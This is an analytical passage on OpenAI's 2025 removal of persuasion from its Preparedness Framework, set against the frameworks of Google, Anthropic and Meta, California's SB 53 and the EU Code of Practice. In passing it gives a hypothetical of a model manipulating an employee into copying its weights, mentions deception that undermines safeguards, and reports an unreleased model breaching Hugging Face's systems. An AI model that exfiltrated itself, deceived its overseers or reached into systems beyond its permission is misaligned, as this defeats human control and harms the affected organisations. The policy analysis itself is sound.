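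OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and its deep research agent Medium for persuasion. No model had reached High when the category disappeared.

### The 2025 removal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

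- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of actor.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

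OpenAI also created Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It promises to study how each might cause harm and to develop better tests. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to this group but did not put persuasion in either group.

OpenAI gives two reasons in a one-paragraph explanation. First, the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI doesn't identify which criteria they fail. Second, OpenAI considers other measures better suited to the problem. It points to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and forbids using them to manipulate political views. It also mentions its investigations of influence operations, a technical standard for labelling where images and videos come from, and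 state laws on the same subject. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying.

### Whether the units explain the removal

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, which makes persuasion less likely to qualify. A campaign that changed an election without killing or gravely injuring anyone could qualify only through economic damage, and that standard is harder to meet. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the threshold treats one death or grave injury as equivalent to $100 million. US agencies commonly value a statistical life at no more than about $14 million, which would make 2,000 deaths equivalent to $28 billion. Purely economic damage must therefore be about seven times as large as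 damage in lives to count as severe.

OpenAI had tracked persuasion for 16 months using almost the same measures of harm. Its 2023 framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severe harm or death to "many individuals". In 2025 OpenAI replaced "many" with "thousands" and kept the dollar figure. Someone could argue that persuasion might kill many people but not thousands, though OpenAI has not made that argument.

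OpenAI made a larger change to how it chose which capabilities to track. In 2023 it wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would be needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. Persuasion qualified because it could contribute to other kinds of disaster. For example, a model could trick an employee into copying its weights, which would not immediately harm anyone but would be a step towards a disaster. The 2025 criteria require the capability itself to create a risk of severe harm, which is a harder test to meet for a capability that mainly contributes to other risks.

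AI self-improvement passed this test even though OpenAI describes its harm without reference to deaths or financial losses. At the highest level, the stated danger is that AI research speeds up so much that the company's oversight can no longer identify new risks or maintain human control. Severe harm would require further steps, which OpenAI calls hard to predict. One could make a similar argument for persuasion. A model that let one group control what voters believe could weaken a country's ability to correct its government, and severe harm might follow. This path is speculative, as is the one OpenAI accepted for self-improvement. A harm is therefore not automatically excluded because it is hard to express in casualties.

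OpenAI's decision to move nuclear risks to its Research Categories doesn't rule out that persuasion failed on severity. The harm from a nuclear weapon is easily counted in casualties, and OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity". It moved them because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified that it can't study the subject fully. The move shows that a risk can meet the severity threshold and still not be tracked, but meeting the threshold could still be necessary.

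Persuasion probably does meet the severity criterion. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that radio propaganda caused about 50,000 deaths in Rwanda, and the Canadian model's estimate for COVID-19 misinformation was 2,800 deaths. Both estimates are uncertain and neither involved AI, but the definition requires only a plausible way to reach the threshold. In the middle case of the imaginary vaccine campaign, with 100 deaths for every 10 million people exposed, an audience of 200 million would lead to 2,000 deaths. In the high case, an audience of 40 million would be enough. Those are very large audiences, but several social networks have larger ones.

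### Applying the other criteria

A causal path from AI persuasion to severe harm is easy to describe, so persuasion meets OpenAI's plausibility criterion. The other three criteria are more difficult.

Persuasiveness can arguably be measured better than the ability to help build a biological weapon. Researchers can run randomised experiments on real political conversations, but they can't ethically let volunteers try to make a pathogen. OpenAI's biological tests instead cover knowledge and skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, from five stages of making a weapon.

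OpenAI, though, wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and biological tests meet this criterion better. One capable terrorist with a good enough assistant might be able to cause an epidemic, but a persuasive chatbot needs to reach millions of people to do severe harm, and the size of its audience depends mostly on things other than the model. A test before release would give a chatbot the same score whether 50,000 people later used it or 2.5 million. On a strict reading, persuasion fails the criterion, and larger experiments would not change that.

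Whether the risk is net new depends on how AI is used. Propaganda caused terrible harm before AI existed, but the criterion also counts outcomes that AI makes possible for less money or on a larger scale. OpenAI includes cybersecurity partly because models could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. For chatbots that a campaign has to advertise, the saving may be small because Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the cost is in finding people willing to talk. But a company could covertly slant an assistant with hundreds of millions of users at almost no cost per conversation, which nobody could do in 2021. Persuasion can therefore meet the criterion in that scenario, although the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found only a small effect.

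The requirement that persuasion meets least well is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Most of the measured effect of a conversation disappears within months. Other people can argue back, journalists can expose an operation, and voters usually get another election. Courts can also annul an election, as Romania's did. Some consequences can't be undone. People can die after refusing a vaccine, and a government that wins through deception might never hold another fair vote. But there is normally time to intervene before either happens.

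Read strictly, the criteria exclude persuasion mainly because its harm is slow and correctable, and because tests of the model don't capture its reach. Someone who read the criteria more loosely could include persuasion, particularly if they read them just as loosely for self-improvement. Both obstacles would remain even if OpenAI measured harm in lost trust or distorted elections instead of deaths and dollars.

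### Other explanations

OpenAI kept part of the old persuasion category, though it doesn't describe the change this way. In 2023 it had put tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. In 2025 deception appeared in a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering appeared in another called Long-range Autonomy. OpenAI mainly dropped the persuasion of customers and citizens. It seems to have decided to separate the ways a model might help itself escape control from the ways people might use it on each other.

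OpenAI may also have wanted to match its competitors. A footnote in the 2025 framework credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published that February, as an influence on the five criteria. Meta had four criteria, which closely match all of OpenAI's except measurability. One of them required that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The footnote documents the borrowing, but it is conjecture that OpenAI adopted the criteria to drop persuasion, or foresaw that they would exclude it.

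A more cynical explanation, also conjecture, is that OpenAI expected its models to reach High and did not want to delay their release. The timing is compatible with this, since every rated model was already at Medium and experiments published soon afterwards found that AI could outperform skilled humans. Refusing to help with pathogens loses a company few customers, but safeguards against persuasion would have lost more, because a model that was bad at persuading people would also be bad at writing job applications, advertisements and speeches.

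OpenAI's record on other risks counts against this explanation. It kept cybersecurity on its list of tracked risks, and in August 2026 it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it did so after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and after another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. So OpenAI was not simply deleting every category that might slow it down. It could still have treated persuasion differently because it believed the danger was smaller.

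Political caution is another possible explanation, though there is even less evidence for it. A company that decides when its chatbot has become too persuasive on immigration or tax is likely to anger one party or the other, a risk that is smaller when it makes similar judgments about nerve agents.

### The case for keeping persuasion on the list

The most detailed objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He objects to both the removal and the framework's structure. Because a risk must meet all five criteria, the framework covers only specific dangers that people have already named and learned to measure. It leaves out severe dangers that are poorly understood, even though poor understanding is little reason to assume they are safe.

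Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion in ways that no company can manage alone, but thinks the company should still track it. He points to the old Critical level, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Labels on AI-generated images and a ban on campaign use would offer little protection against such a model.

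That argument is convincing for the Critical level, which describes persuasion far beyond any measured effect, but less convincing for existing models. The defence of OpenAI's decision is that today's harm depends on who uses a model, whom they reach and whether they hide their identity, which a company can observe only after release. OpenAI's investigators found the Iranian operation by looking at how accounts used ChatGPT, and a persuasion score for the underlying model would not have revealed it. A limit on persuasiveness would also restrict honest uses, such as debunking conspiracy theories.

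Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, who also saw the removal as a shift in approach. OpenAI commits to publishing capability results for each Tracked Category when it releases a major model, so outsiders lost regular persuasion results when the category ended. Investigations can't replace those results, because they show what the company caught, not what its models can do. They also don't protect users from the company itself, which would be best placed to run a slanted assistant.

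OpenAI could have met much of the criticism with little added obligation by making persuasion a Research Category. It would have had to keep working on threat models and tests and share summaries of the results where feasible, but no capability level would have blocked a release. The criteria for Research Categories require only that a capability could cause or contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI had rated persuasion as a possible contributor to catastrophe 16 months earlier. In 2025, OpenAI explained why it was not tracking persuasion but gave no separate reason for leaving it out of the Research Categories.

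### Google's exploratory level

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. A CCL is a level of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The company presented the new CCL as a way to put its earlier research on manipulation into practice.

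Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) contains the current wording. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of its interactions with them. It must be able to do so in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk has barely begun.

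Google's framework doesn't define severe scale by a number of deaths or dollars, for manipulation or any other risk. This lets Google include harm to an election without putting a dollar value on it. But nobody outside the company can check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Two careful people could look at the same 13-point shift in opinion and disagree about whether it was reasonable to expect severe harm.

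The definition also leaves out much of what influence operations do. It covers interactions with the model, so it includes a chatbot that argues with voters but not a model that writes thousands of articles for fake news sites. It would cover the cloned Telegram account only if people who received Claude's words through a human operator count as interacting with the model.

The two companies agree about the pace of the harm but draw different conclusions from it. OpenAI does not track a capability whose harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Google tracks manipulation, but cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the possibility of social defences as reasons not to demand very expensive protection against model theft. It recommends the same security level for manipulation as for CBRN and cyber misuse, and higher levels only for models that can greatly accelerate or automate AI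 research. Google's approach is more sensible for slow harms, because it takes the speed of a risk into account when choosing a response but still monitors the risk.

If a model reaches the level, Google would have to prepare a safety case before releasing it externally. A safety case is a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. In April 2026, Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but it set none for manipulation. A model that could noticeably distort a regional election, for example, might not trigger either kind of level.

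Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the new category, listing harmful manipulation among the framework's four risk domains. Google concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level (CCL). Its tests for harmful manipulation are based on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026).

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic never tracked persuasion. It acknowledged in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive models could be risky, but left them out of its commitments because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. This reason is close to OpenAI's criterion of measurability and does not involve casualty figures. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had illustrated catastrophic risk with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI's units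 were already common in the industry.

Meta's 2025 framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. It describes catastrophic outcomes without setting a number of deaths. Across the four companies, the units used to measure harm show little connection to the decision to track persuasion. OpenAI used numbers and included persuasion at first, then excluded it. Google and Meta used no numbers, and only Google included persuasion.

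### Legal thresholds in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. In the middle case of the vaccine example, a campaign would cause more than 50 deaths once it reached a little over 5 million people.

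The law would probably not cover that campaign anyway. The deaths would happen one at a time over months, so they would be hard to describe as a single incident. SB 53 also limits catastrophic risk to certain conduct by a model: expert-level help with CBRN weapons, evading its developer's or user's control, and cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that it commits without meaningful human oversight. Theft by false pretences is one of those crimes, so an autonomous AI fraudster could qualify if it took more than $1 billion in one incident, but a chatbot that talked a million people out of voting could not. Persuasion is missing from both OpenAI's list and California's, even though OpenAI's threshold for deaths is at least 40 times as high. This is further evidence that persuasion's absence depends less on the size of the threshold than on the type of event each list was written for.

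The European Union took a different approach in its *Code of Practice* (2025), which helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. The code's objectives include protecting democracy and the rule of law alongside health and safety. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess at least four risks, which the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

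| Framework or law | Threshold for the most serious harm | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Severe harm or death of many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not covered |
| Google, 2026 | "Severe scale", with no figure | Exploratory level |
| Meta, 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes, with no figure | Not covered |
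| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not listed |
| EU Code of Practice | No casualty or dollar minimum | One of four named risks |

### What OpenAI does under the European code

The code led OpenAI to address manipulation again, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations in California and Europe. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. It also gives California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion as examples of systemic risk rather than as a minimum. OpenAI can evidently include both casualty figures and harm to democracy in one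 framework when a regulator expects it to.

OpenAI treats the four risks unevenly. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, and sets three tiers of capability for each. For harmful manipulation, it has no tiers and is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach. It argues that monitoring after release often addresses influence operations better than testing a model beforehand.

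This repeats OpenAI's second reason from 2025, that other measures suit the problem better, but drops the claim that persuasion falls outside the definition of harm. The best-supported explanation of how OpenAI treats persuasion is therefore that it believes the useful controls come after release. OpenAI kept this reason when the threshold changed, but made the argument about severe harm only where it could choose its own definition.

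The belief is reasonable, but it leaves unclear how OpenAI would meet the code, whose signatories promise to analyse each of the four risks and determine whether it is acceptable. Monitoring can uncover an operation already under way, but without a tier or a test, it is hard to see how OpenAI could determine before a release that a new model's powers of manipulation were acceptable, or what result would lead it to decide that they weren't.

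OpenAI has not changed its framework to match. When it published the legal document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On 1 September it was still using the existing version, under which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates Astra as the company's first model with critical cyber capabilities. In August, OpenAI described planned changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not mention persuasion.
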